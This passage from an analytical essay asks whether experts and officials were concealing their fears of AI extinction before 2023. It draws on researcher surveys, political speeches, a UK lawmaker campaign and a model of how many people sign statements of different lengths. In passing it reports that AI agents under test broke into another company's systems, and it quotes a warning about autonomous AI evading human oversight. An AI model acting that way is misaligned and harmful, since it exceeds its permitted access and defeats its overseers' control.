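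A monthly count, for 2022 and 2023, of researchers who mentioned extinction in public for the first time would be a better test than one observer's impression, but nobody seems to have published one. The signatures are a poor substitute because the list does not show which signatories had previously kept quiet and which had been saying the same thing for years. The evidence that public speech increased is therefore mainly prominent cases and Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation, while there is much more evidence on private belief.

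### What researchers said anonymously

AI Impacts surveyed researchers between 12 June and 3 August 2022, and again between 5 and 24 October 2023. All four events happened between the two surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the results. The first survey received 738 replies from people who had published at two leading conferences. The second covered six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies.

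Participants in both surveys were asked to assume that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent both times, but the average fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of researchers who gave that outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent.

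This fall is too large to be a sampling accident. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points. The wider pool of researchers is also unlikely to explain the fall, since those from the four added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two.

People's private estimates of AI risk stayed level or fell during a year in which public warnings became much more prominent. The estimates should have risen if people had treated Hinton's and Bengio's alarm as evidence, as they do in an informational cascade. This fits revelation, in which people voice a worry they already had, better than persuasion.

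AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. Of the 2,052 people who replied, 1,580 remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake.

| | Summer 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 738 | 2,778 | 2,052 |
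| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Share who want AI safety research to have a higher priority | 68% | 70% | 72% |

The third row comes from a separate question that mentions extinction directly. Its median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but this could happen even if only a few researchers changed their minds, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 or 10. In 2023, about 47 per cent of researchers, averaged over the three versions of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance, so the median was usually 5 per cent. In December 2024, 51 per cent did, which moved the median to 10 per cent.

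The average answer to this question in 2024 was 18.3 per cent. This isn't comparable with the 9 per cent from 2023, which comes from the question with five outcomes, so the difference doesn't show that researchers had become twice as worried. The 2024 figure also covers more than extinction. Aaron Scher of MIRI told an interviewer in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median researcher sees about a 10 per cent chance "that this technology kills us all". The question he was citing also counted futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

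The small rise by the end of 2024 could reflect slow persuasion, more capable systems or a change in who answered. It came a year and a half after the extinction statement, so it is weak evidence of the statement's effect.

### A worry can become more urgent without becoming larger

The forecasts in the fourth row weaken the case for revelation. Researchers estimated when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at everything. Their estimate moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. So researchers' private opinions changed in that period about when powerful AI would arrive, but not about how likely it was to end in disaster.

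In 2022, a researcher might have seen a 5 per cent chance of extinction from machines she expected in about forty years, and reasonably left the subject to others. By October 2023, she might expect the machines in about twenty-five years and still put the chance at 5 per cent. If she now mentions the risk in her lectures, it is because the problem is close enough to bother with, not because she has become less afraid of her colleagues. Her answers about extinction would be the same in both years, as they would also be if she had been hiding her view.

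This is roughly what Hinton said had happened to him, and a shock that reached all researchers at once, such as GPT-4, would produce it. Risk estimates that stayed flat are therefore evidence against researchers having come to see AI as more dangerous, but not against their having changed their minds about when advanced AI would arrive.

The totals would also barely change if a hundred researchers became alarmed after reading Hinton and another hundred became calmer after using GPT-4 and finding it clumsy. AI Impacts did not follow the same people from year to year. The researchers who began to speak in 2023 may number a few hundred in a field of many thousands, so even a large change in their private views might not noticeably change the average.

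### Who replied, and what they had to assume

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required people to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions covered extinction without naming a mechanism that could cause it. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

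Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey, as she does most emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. Because about 85 per cent of those invited did not reply, such a difference could affect the results a great deal. For illustration, if 38 per cent of those who replied gave at least a 10 per cent chance to the worst outcome, but only 20 per cent of the others would have, the figure for everyone invited would be about 23 per cent.

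Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so most people could not have decided whether to take part based on their views about extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her most useful check was to look separately at people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. These people are unlikely to have taken part to register their alarm, and their median was also 5 per cent.

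Her evidence makes it unlikely that a group of committed worriers produced the 5 per cent median. It is a weaker answer to Dietterich, since someone who has barely thought about a question may pick 5 per cent because it sounds suitably small.

The wording matters less, however, for judging whether opinion changed than for judging how worried researchers are. AI Impacts asked nearly identical questions in 2022 and 2023, so a leading question would have pushed the answers in the same direction both times and cannot easily explain the fall. A change in who replied could explain it. After a year of headlines about extinction, researchers tired of the subject might have deleted the email or answered to push back. The response rate dropped only slightly between 2022 and 2023 but had fallen to 10 per cent by December 2024, so the last comparison is the least reliable.

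Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the surveys, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The surveys are therefore weakest as evidence about a group that was among the most likely to keep quiet out of fear before 2023.

### Three per cent

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London asked AI researchers what one thing about AI most worried them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and avoided leading questions by letting researchers answer in their own words. Only about 3 per cent named an existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

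The survey was large, with 4,260 people in the final analysis, but most of the 99,516 published AI researchers invited did not take part. The team reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who began the survey, whereas AI Impacts gives 4 per cent, which counts only those whose answers entered the analysis.

Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, cautions that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story". Four per cent worried about keeping advanced AI aligned with human values or under human control, and 1 per cent feared that automation would leave people without power or purpose. The team could put one answer in up to three categories, so the three groups may overlap and together make up at most about 8 per cent.

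O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe, since this treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. But their own question also leaves out information, because a researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the century may still be most worried about fake videos, which already exist. The AI Impacts surveys show a similar order of concerns. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, 83 per cent of participants thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

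The two surveys can therefore both be right, and together they describe researchers who take the danger seriously without dwelling on it. This weakens the claim that a silence hid widespread alarm. A year after the extinction statement, researchers answering anonymously could write whatever they liked without risk to their careers, and very few wrote about extinction.

Karanam infers that the language of existential risk has spread from a small group in Silicon Valley into the mainstream, because people in universities and in industry mentioned it about equally often. That would support the view that the subject had become easier to raise. But her team had not asked the question before 2023, so the share who mentioned it might have been 1 per cent or 6 per cent in 2022.

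### The doubters did not fall silent

TVW reports that in 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun was still arguing that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that the greater danger is a few companies controlling the AI through which people get their information. A scientist with his reputation can safely disagree with Hinton and Bengio, so his example is weak evidence of what a junior sceptic would dare to say. Still, Hinton and Bengio's authority was not enough to persuade a colleague who shared their Turing Award and knew the technology as well as they did.

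Many less famous researchers remained unimpressed too. AI Impacts asked researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59 per cent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and in October 2023, 55 per cent did. A doctoral student who raised the subject after the extinction statement could mention Hinton, but her listener probably still thought the concerns were largely due to misunderstandings. AI Impacts did not ask in either survey whether researchers with this view would think less of someone for raising the subject.

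### Public concern

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that the coverage had set off an availability cascade, which would have made ordinary people more worried as they heard more about extinction. About 60 per cent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, and that share stayed roughly level. Searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the British government's AI summit in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

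The researchers also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Most of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, and they were arguing for talking about jobs and children instead. Search counts are also a crude measure of concern, because someone who has heard about a danger on the news doesn't need to look it up.

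Public concern stayed level, which counts against an availability cascade but is little evidence of whether experts felt freer to speak. Any stigma was among specialists. If six in ten people already told pollsters they were worried, there was little silence among the public to break.

By October 2026 the public was uneasy about AI, though not only about extinction. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. A single poll cannot show how much of this unease dates from 2023, and this one followed a summer in which AI companies admitted several serious failures.

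### A second wave of warnings

Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared that if nothing terrible happened for some years, the warnings of 2023 would start to look silly, perhaps by 2028, and that experts and politicians would be harder to convince. For a time this seemed to be happening. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg analysis from September 2026, describes the "doomers" as apparently losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention turned to AI's economic promise and risks.

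That changed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

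Others followed within days. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date.

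This order resembles a reputational cascade. The first to speak had just left his job, and the next was a safety specialist employed to think about such dangers. But the Hugging Face attack was also a common shock, and some of these people had already spoken publicly. Christiano, for example, had published his estimates of the chance of an AI takeover in April 2023, between the pause letter and Hinton's departure.

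In the same period, the non-profit Palisade Research released on-camera interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom talked openly about extinction. These interviews have a similar limitation. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, notes that the organisers found the interviewees through their own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that safety teams were over-represented. The series shows that such employees can now speak under their own names, but not how many of their colleagues would want to.

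Coxon also claimed that some silence remained. He wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). If he is right, some company leaders were still falsifying their preferences three years after the extinction statement. The claim comes from one insider, who had just left in protest and named nobody. It is still plausible, because an executive could sign the 2023 statement without saying publicly that he thought the danger was large and close.

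A small survey suggests that researchers' private estimates had not changed dramatically by October 2026. In the first nine days of that month, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, and just over four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 per cent or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. This is close to the AI Impacts figures for 2023, but the margin of error is about ten points either way, and Cybernews asked a different question.

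### Separating the statement from everything else

A researcher who first mentioned extinction in June 2023 had seen all four events in the previous eleven weeks. She might have been responding to GPT-4, to Hinton or to the statement, and might not know which. The events also influenced one another. GPT-4 alarmed some of the people who signed the pause letter, and Hinton's name carried more weight on the extinction statement because he had just left Google to speak freely. If each event made the next one easier, their effects cannot simply be added up, and the statement might have achieved much less without the earlier events.

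The companies' different reactions can be used to isolate part of the effect. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta could all use GPT-4 and read about Hinton, but only Meta's employees saw that their own leaders had not signed the extinction statement. Suppose someone reviewed these researchers' posts and publications and found that the share who mentioned extinction rose from 4 to 10 per cent at Google DeepMind after 30 May, but only from 3 to 5 per cent at Meta. The extra four points at Google DeepMind would be a rough estimate of how much leaders' signatures add.

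These numbers are invented, and even with real ones the comparison would be weakened by differences between the two groups that existed before the statement. LeCun ran Meta's AI research and mocked such fears in public, so the company may have attracted researchers who did not share them. These differences would matter less if data from the months before May showed the two groups changing in parallel, and they diverged only after the statement.

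Exact dates would help too. If experts were each reacting to GPT-4, first statements should have surged in late March and April and then declined. If they were reacting to one another, first statements should have risen again after Hinton's departure and after 30 May, with junior staff speaking last. Papers can come out months after they are written, so blog posts, talks and social media are better sources for these dates.

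Neither method would show what the speakers had believed beforehand. That would have required anonymous surveys, before and after, asking how large the risk was and when it would arrive, how many colleagues they thought agreed with them, and whether they had ever raised the subject at work. People who had been keeping quiet about their views would have given the same answers about the risk both times but changed their guess about their colleagues, while people alarmed by GPT-4 would have changed their answers about the size or timing of the risk. The 2022 survey of language researchers is the closest to this that exists. Repeating it now would show whether their guesses about the field had changed, but not which events since then caused the change.

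The next expert statement could provide better evidence. Before releasing it, the organisers could send the list of signatories to a randomly chosen half of a large group of researchers, wait a week, and ask everyone in the group whether they had discussed the subject with a colleague. The difference between the halves would measure the effect of learning who had signed. To measure the effect of everyone learning this at once, the organisers would instead have to announce the names openly in some departments and not in others.

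## Did officials speak more freely after 2023?

A researcher who says that AI could cause extinction mainly risks her colleagues' good opinion, while a minister has to consider voters, her party and the newspapers, and will be asked what she plans to do. Unlike the citizens in Kuran's model, the minister can also affect the outcome, because her words can commit her department or unsettle investors. She may therefore keep quiet about a danger even if nobody would think less of her for mentioning it.

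A list of experts can protect a lawmaker from ridicule, though it doesn't settle what she should do. García Martínez (2025) describes how this works in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She briefs British lawmakers for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. If she opens by claiming that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker asks how, and she has to make the case with no authority of her own. So she says instead that Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies have warned of extinction, and hands over the names on the extinction statement. Some lawmakers are surprised to see Bill Gates among them. They can later tell a sceptical constituent the same thing without having to explain how AI might kill people.

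No survey like those of AI Impacts seems to have asked ministers anonymously about extinction, so their private views are harder to establish than those of researchers, and harder to trace than their own public statements.

### Quoting a warning

In spring 2023, reporters twice asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the idea that AI might kill everyone. The first time, soon after the pause letter, Peter Doocy of Fox News read her Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed, remarked on his delivery and thanked him "for the drama", according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

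On 30 May 2023, a reporter asked press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre whether President Biden agreed with the experts behind that day's extinction statement. According to Rev's transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and Director Shalanda Young* (2023), she answered without joking that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be reduced first. She did not say whether Biden agreed. She also attributed the statement to Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement.

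Her second answer was more respectful, but the questions were too different for a fair comparison. The first quoted one man's prediction of near-certain death, and the second cited a large group of experts who had given no probability. The mistake about Musk also suggests that she did not know who had signed the statement, and so could not have used the signatories as cover.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had already discussed the subject with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before their names appeared on the extinction statement. Their joint account of the meeting, UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), includes "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. If anyone made it easier for Sunak to raise the subject, it was probably these three in person.

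Sunak shared the statement online and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk and that he wanted to reassure them, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He acknowledged other people's worry without saying whether he shared it. The day after the statement's release, Hayward (2023) noted in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* that the government still favoured the light-touch, "pro-innovation" approach it had announced in March.

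By October, Sunak was willing to say more. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said in his own voice that humanity could lose control of AI completely "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then quoted the extinction statement in full, and immediately added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. Despite these qualifications, Heale (2023) wrote in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, published in the Spectator, a magazine sympathetic to Sunak's party, that "Dr Doom" seemed an apt nickname for him at certain points in the speech.

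Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, relied even more on the experts. In a speech to the G20 group of large economies, she called it telling that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted political leaders to regulate it (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). A few days later, on 13 September, she quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech, the Commission president's main annual address to the European Parliament. ANSA (2023) reported that she used it to support her call for a global panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She had opened the speech by reminding her audience that Europeans would vote in just under 300 days (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*), so she evidently did not think the word "extinction"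 would hurt her much with voters.

Quoting experts' warnings is safer for a politician than giving her own view. If a warning later looks foolish, she can say she was passing on what leading scientists had told her, so her quotation is weak evidence of what she believes. It can still help to break a silence, because it shows other officials that a leader of her rank considers the subject respectable enough for a major speech.

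Governments went further at the AI safety summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, warned in their own names of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional. Because they published the text together, none had to go first. But they did not mention extinction, and a catastrophe could fall short of that. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) again promised people "peace of mind".

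Very few politicians signed the experts' statements. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction from AI when ControlAI began its campaign in late 2024. Members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found, made this assessment and acknowledge the conflict of interest.

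### The official at dinner

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, believes many officials are more worried about AI than they admit. His 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until they became superintelligent and wiped people out, and he thought this could start in as little as three years.

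Soares thinks the advocates misjudged their audience. They talked about a small, respectable danger because they expected a politician to find extinction absurd, but the politician was already thinking about it. If this is right, both sides were hiding the same concern, and the advocates' caution made it look rarer than it was.

Soares reports a similar gap between private and public views in Congress. Some members privately praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, but none had been willing to endorse it publicly when he wrote the essay. Retired officials were much less reluctant. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, several of whom had held senior posts in earlier administrations. Five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified endorsement. One would expect this difference if holding office makes candour riskier,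 but retired officials also have more time to read books and fewer staff to advise them against endorsing one.

People have told Soares that officials are probably just saying what they know their supporters want to hear. This can happen even at a private dinner. An official who plays down his fears to reporters may exaggerate them to a guest from MIRI, falsifying his preferences both times. The other guests' milder views count slightly against this explanation, since an official who wanted only to please the table could have agreed with them about the Iranians. But the official at this dinner knew who the guests were, and Soares had just urged everyone to be frank.

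The story also has the usual weaknesses of an anecdote. Soares does not name the official, so nobody can ask him about it, and a politician who accepts such an invitation is more likely than most to be interested in AI. Soares appears to tell the same story in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, so that account is not a second piece of evidence. He adds that he has talked to a variety of elected officials since mid-2023 and that frank conversations have gone well, but he does not say how many went badly.

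The praise for the book is slightly better evidence of a gap between private and public views, because the people who praised it in private did not endorse it in public. Even so, a member of Congress might enjoy the book, find it alarming and still think its central claim is too strong to endorse.

### What lawmakers will sign

García Martínez distrusts private praise because lawmakers are too polite to tell a visitor that her argument is stupid or that she has wasted their time. She pays more attention to what they do afterwards, such as introducing her to colleagues or hosting an event. She values a signature on ControlAI's campaign statement most, because signing can hurt a politician politically if the public disagrees.

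García Martínez and her colleagues started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. She writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that all the staffers and MPs who saw a draft of the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025, she had briefed over 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about one in three had signed. A year later the campaign had 125 supporters, and about 48.5 per cent of lawmakers who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, according to lgonza.

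The people who made the prediction knew Parliament well, but they were wrong. Their error doesn't necessarily show pluralistic ignorance, because most lawmakers had no opinion to hide. García Martínez found that 80 to 85 per cent of those she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used chatbots for small tasks such as help with a speech. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said in December 2025 that most lawmakers still had not heard about superintelligence and its dangers (California Insider's *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). A lawmaker who first hears of the danger in a 45-minute briefing and then signs has been persuaded of a new view, rather than freed to express one they already held.

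A lawmaker could also sign the statement while thinking extinction very unlikely. Its first sentence reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority. A lawmaker can accept that as a fact about what others have said, just as von der Leyen could quote it. Signatories themselves claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. These are serious commitments, but neither depends on extinction being likely.

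### Was it a cascade?

García Martínez describes three stages of growth that closely resemble a threshold model. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to recruit, because they had no colleagues to point to and felt they were taking a bigger risk. Numbers then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, and other lawmakers found it easier to sign once they saw people they trusted on the list.

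She wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the published totals suggest that recruitment had already slowed:

| Date | Supporters | New supporters per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 23 (a third of the first 70 briefed) | About 4, counting from late 2024 |
| 11 December 2025 | Just over 100 | About 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | About 5 |

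At the end of July 2026, Fortune (2026) still gave the total as more than 125, fewer than one in ten of the country's parliamentarians. As her account implies, the campaign sped up sharply in the second half of 2025, but it then slowed. It may have run out of lawmakers with low thresholds, or its small team may have spent more time on debates and legislation.

The faster growth in 2025 is not clear evidence of falling fear either. Introductions from colleagues get campaigners into offices that had ignored their emails, so they can recruit more lawmakers even if each one is no more willing to sign than before. The share who signed after a meeting rose from about a third to nearly half, but lawmakers introduced by a colleague are probably more sympathetic to begin with. García Martínez also mentions two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI's progress.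 Either could have persuaded lawmakers who never looked at the list of supporters.

If voters were the main obstacle to signing, members of the House of Lords, who never face an election, should sign more readily than MPs. Up to February 2026, García Martínez had given first briefings to about 59 MPs, 49 peers and 31 members of the devolved legislatures. By May, about 46 MPs, 46 peers and 32 devolved members had signed. The ratio of signatures to briefings was higher for peers than for MPs, but it was also higher for devolved members, who have to win elections too. This is a rough test, and the ratios are not success rates, because some people signed without a briefing. Still, they give little reason to think that fear of voters held most lawmakers back.

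Voters may even favour candour. In a YouGov poll conducted with ControlAI, 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them. But the question was about regulation, and a politician could win those voters over without mentioning extinction.

Ministers are in a different position from the backbenchers on the list. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, they held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza's count of official disclosures. Such meetings are part of a minister's job and do not show that companies dictated policy. But a minister who spends her week discussing investment with AI companies may well feel that she has something to lose by warning about their products, whatever her constituents think.

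### A colder climate in 2025

The British and American governments, which had taken the lead at Bletchley, changed their tone in February 2025. At an AI summit in Paris, the new American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

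These changes made clear what officials should emphasise, but they did not end talk of catastrophe. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced his institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. García Martínez quotes him as saying there that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that it "must be avoided at all costs". Kyle cited an international report led by Bengio, but the judgement was his own, and unlike Sunak, he did not go on to assure people that they could sleep soundly. He spoke about the danger more plainly than Sunak had, even though he belonged to a different party and had just removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

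Vance, too, was willing to discuss the danger. Some months after Paris, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might carry on. According to MIRI's essay, some of Soares's friends took this to mean that Vance was set on a suicidal race, while Soares was encouraged that Vance had engaged with the problem. Both readings fit his answer, and readers can infer little from it about how likely he thought the danger was.

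The argument about China suggests that politicians faced a new risk when they spoke about extinction. In March 2023, they risked sounding ridiculous. By 2025, American politicians also risked sounding as if they wanted their country to lose. Senator Ted Cruz had argued that AI regulation would put the United States behind China. Hinton's signature helps against ridicule, but it doesn't help against someone who accepts the danger and says that a rival will build the technology anyway.

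### When the leaders change

British legislators kept speaking after the change of tone. MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence in December 2025, and the House of Lords held two debates in January that touched on it. By then, peers could cite the head of MI5, the domestic security service, as well as scientists. A House of Lords Library briefing quotes his warning about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". In March 2026, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

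Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who drafted that amendment with ControlAI's help, also introduced a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law. Sobel and his colleagues were saying in Parliament what few politicians would have said in 2022, but they had not persuaded the government to act. Labour ministers had still not delivered the binding regulation that, according to the ControlAI statement, they had promised.

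ControlAI has also given briefings in Canada, which Miotti says in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. In the United States in 2026, some legislators endorsed calls by employees of AI companies to prepare for a slowdown, while President Donald Trump rejected guardrails on the technology. His position did not silence those legislators, but it may have deterred others. There is no count of members of Congress who agreed with the employees and kept quiet.

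Legislators therefore seem more likely than ministers to still feel free to speak after a change of leader. A backbencher who has signed a public statement would look foolish if she disowned it, and her name on it continues to reassure colleagues whoever is in power. A minister speaks for a government, and her successor can drop the subject without retracting anything. In the United States there was little to retract, because Biden's press secretary had never said that the president agreed with the experts.

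Former ministers can speak more freely than serving ones. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, minister for AI under Sunak, as a supporter. He may have been worried in office and waited until he left to sign, or he may have become worried afterwards. A better test will come if one of the campaign's current supporters becomes minister for AI, because they will have to repeat their warning, explain it away or avoid the question.

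## Why do few words help to break a silence, and what do they cost?

MPs and staffers told ControlAI that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", following the common drafting rule of leaving out whatever might put people off. But in its 2023 statement, the Center for AI Safety kept "extinction" and left out almost everything else, including how AI might kill people and what anyone should do to prevent it.

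Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. They did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", he said, because that "dilutes the message". A long menu can dilute the message by reducing the number of people who sign and by making each signature harder to interpret.

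### One claim or thirty

Suppose 1,000 experts are worried about AI, and each will sign a statement only if they accept every clause. If each expert accepts any given clause with probability 0.8, regardless of which other clauses they accept, the expected number of signers is 1,000 × 0.8ⁿ, where *n* is the number of clauses. That gives 800 signers for one clause, about 328 for five, and about one for thirty.

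Real opinions are correlated, though not perfectly. Someone who wants governments to license AI companies will probably want them to inspect the companies too. If the correlation were perfect, the same 800 people would accept all thirty clauses and the statement's length would not matter. For an intermediate case, suppose the experts fall into two camps of 500. Members of the keener camp accept any clause with probability 0.95 and members of the other with probability 0.65, so the average is still 0.8.

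| Number of clauses | Signers if opinions are independent | Signers if there are two camps | Share of the two-camp signers who come from the keener camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 59% |
| 5 | 328 | 445 | 87% |
| 10 | 107 | 306 | 98% |
| 30 | 1 | 107 | Almost 100% |

The thirty-clause text now keeps 107 signers instead of one, but nearly all of them come from the same camp. This defeats the purpose if the organisers want to show that the worry extends beyond one faction, because a sceptical colleague who sees 107 people agreeing on thirty policies has some reason to call them a faction.

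A shorter text also gives organisers more names to start with, which matters if some people will sign only after enough others have. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute personally collected hundreds of signatures from researchers and people in the industry weeks before it published the pause letter. If organisers can approach only 100 experts in this way, and 80% of them agree with each clause independently of the others, they can expect about 80 names for a text with one clause and 33 for a text with five. A researcher who will sign once she sees 50 names would join the first list but not the second. Her name could then bring in someone who was waiting for a few more.

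However, the pause letter ran to several paragraphs and still attracted more than 50,000 signatures in under two months. Its weakness was that few of them came from the leading AI companies. Hinton did not sign it either. He was reluctant to criticise Google while he worked there, and he told CNN that a pause was unrealistic because the United States and China were competing (Fortune, 2023). He had no such objection to the extinction statement, which made no request that anyone could call unrealistic. For Hinton, and probably for the company heads, the letter's main defect was its demand for a pause, so cutting every other sentence would not have helped.

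### Words that everyone has read

A news report can quote a 22-word sentence in full. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, told readers that his quotation was "not a sample quote but the whole thing". DW also printed the full sentence, and Sunak and von der Leyen later read it out in speeches. Anyone who came across the statement in one of these places knew exactly what the signers had signed and could assume that other people knew it too. In Lewis's account, common knowledge requires a public fact like this, which people can expect others to have seen in the same form.

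Journalists have to choose extracts from a longer letter. Ann may read that experts want a six-month pause, while Bob reads that companies have lost control of a race to build digital minds. Each then knows that the other has heard of the letter, but not what the other thinks it contains. Even signers may not know the whole text. One early signer of the pause letter admitted to Struckman and Kupiec that he or she "didn't read it all".

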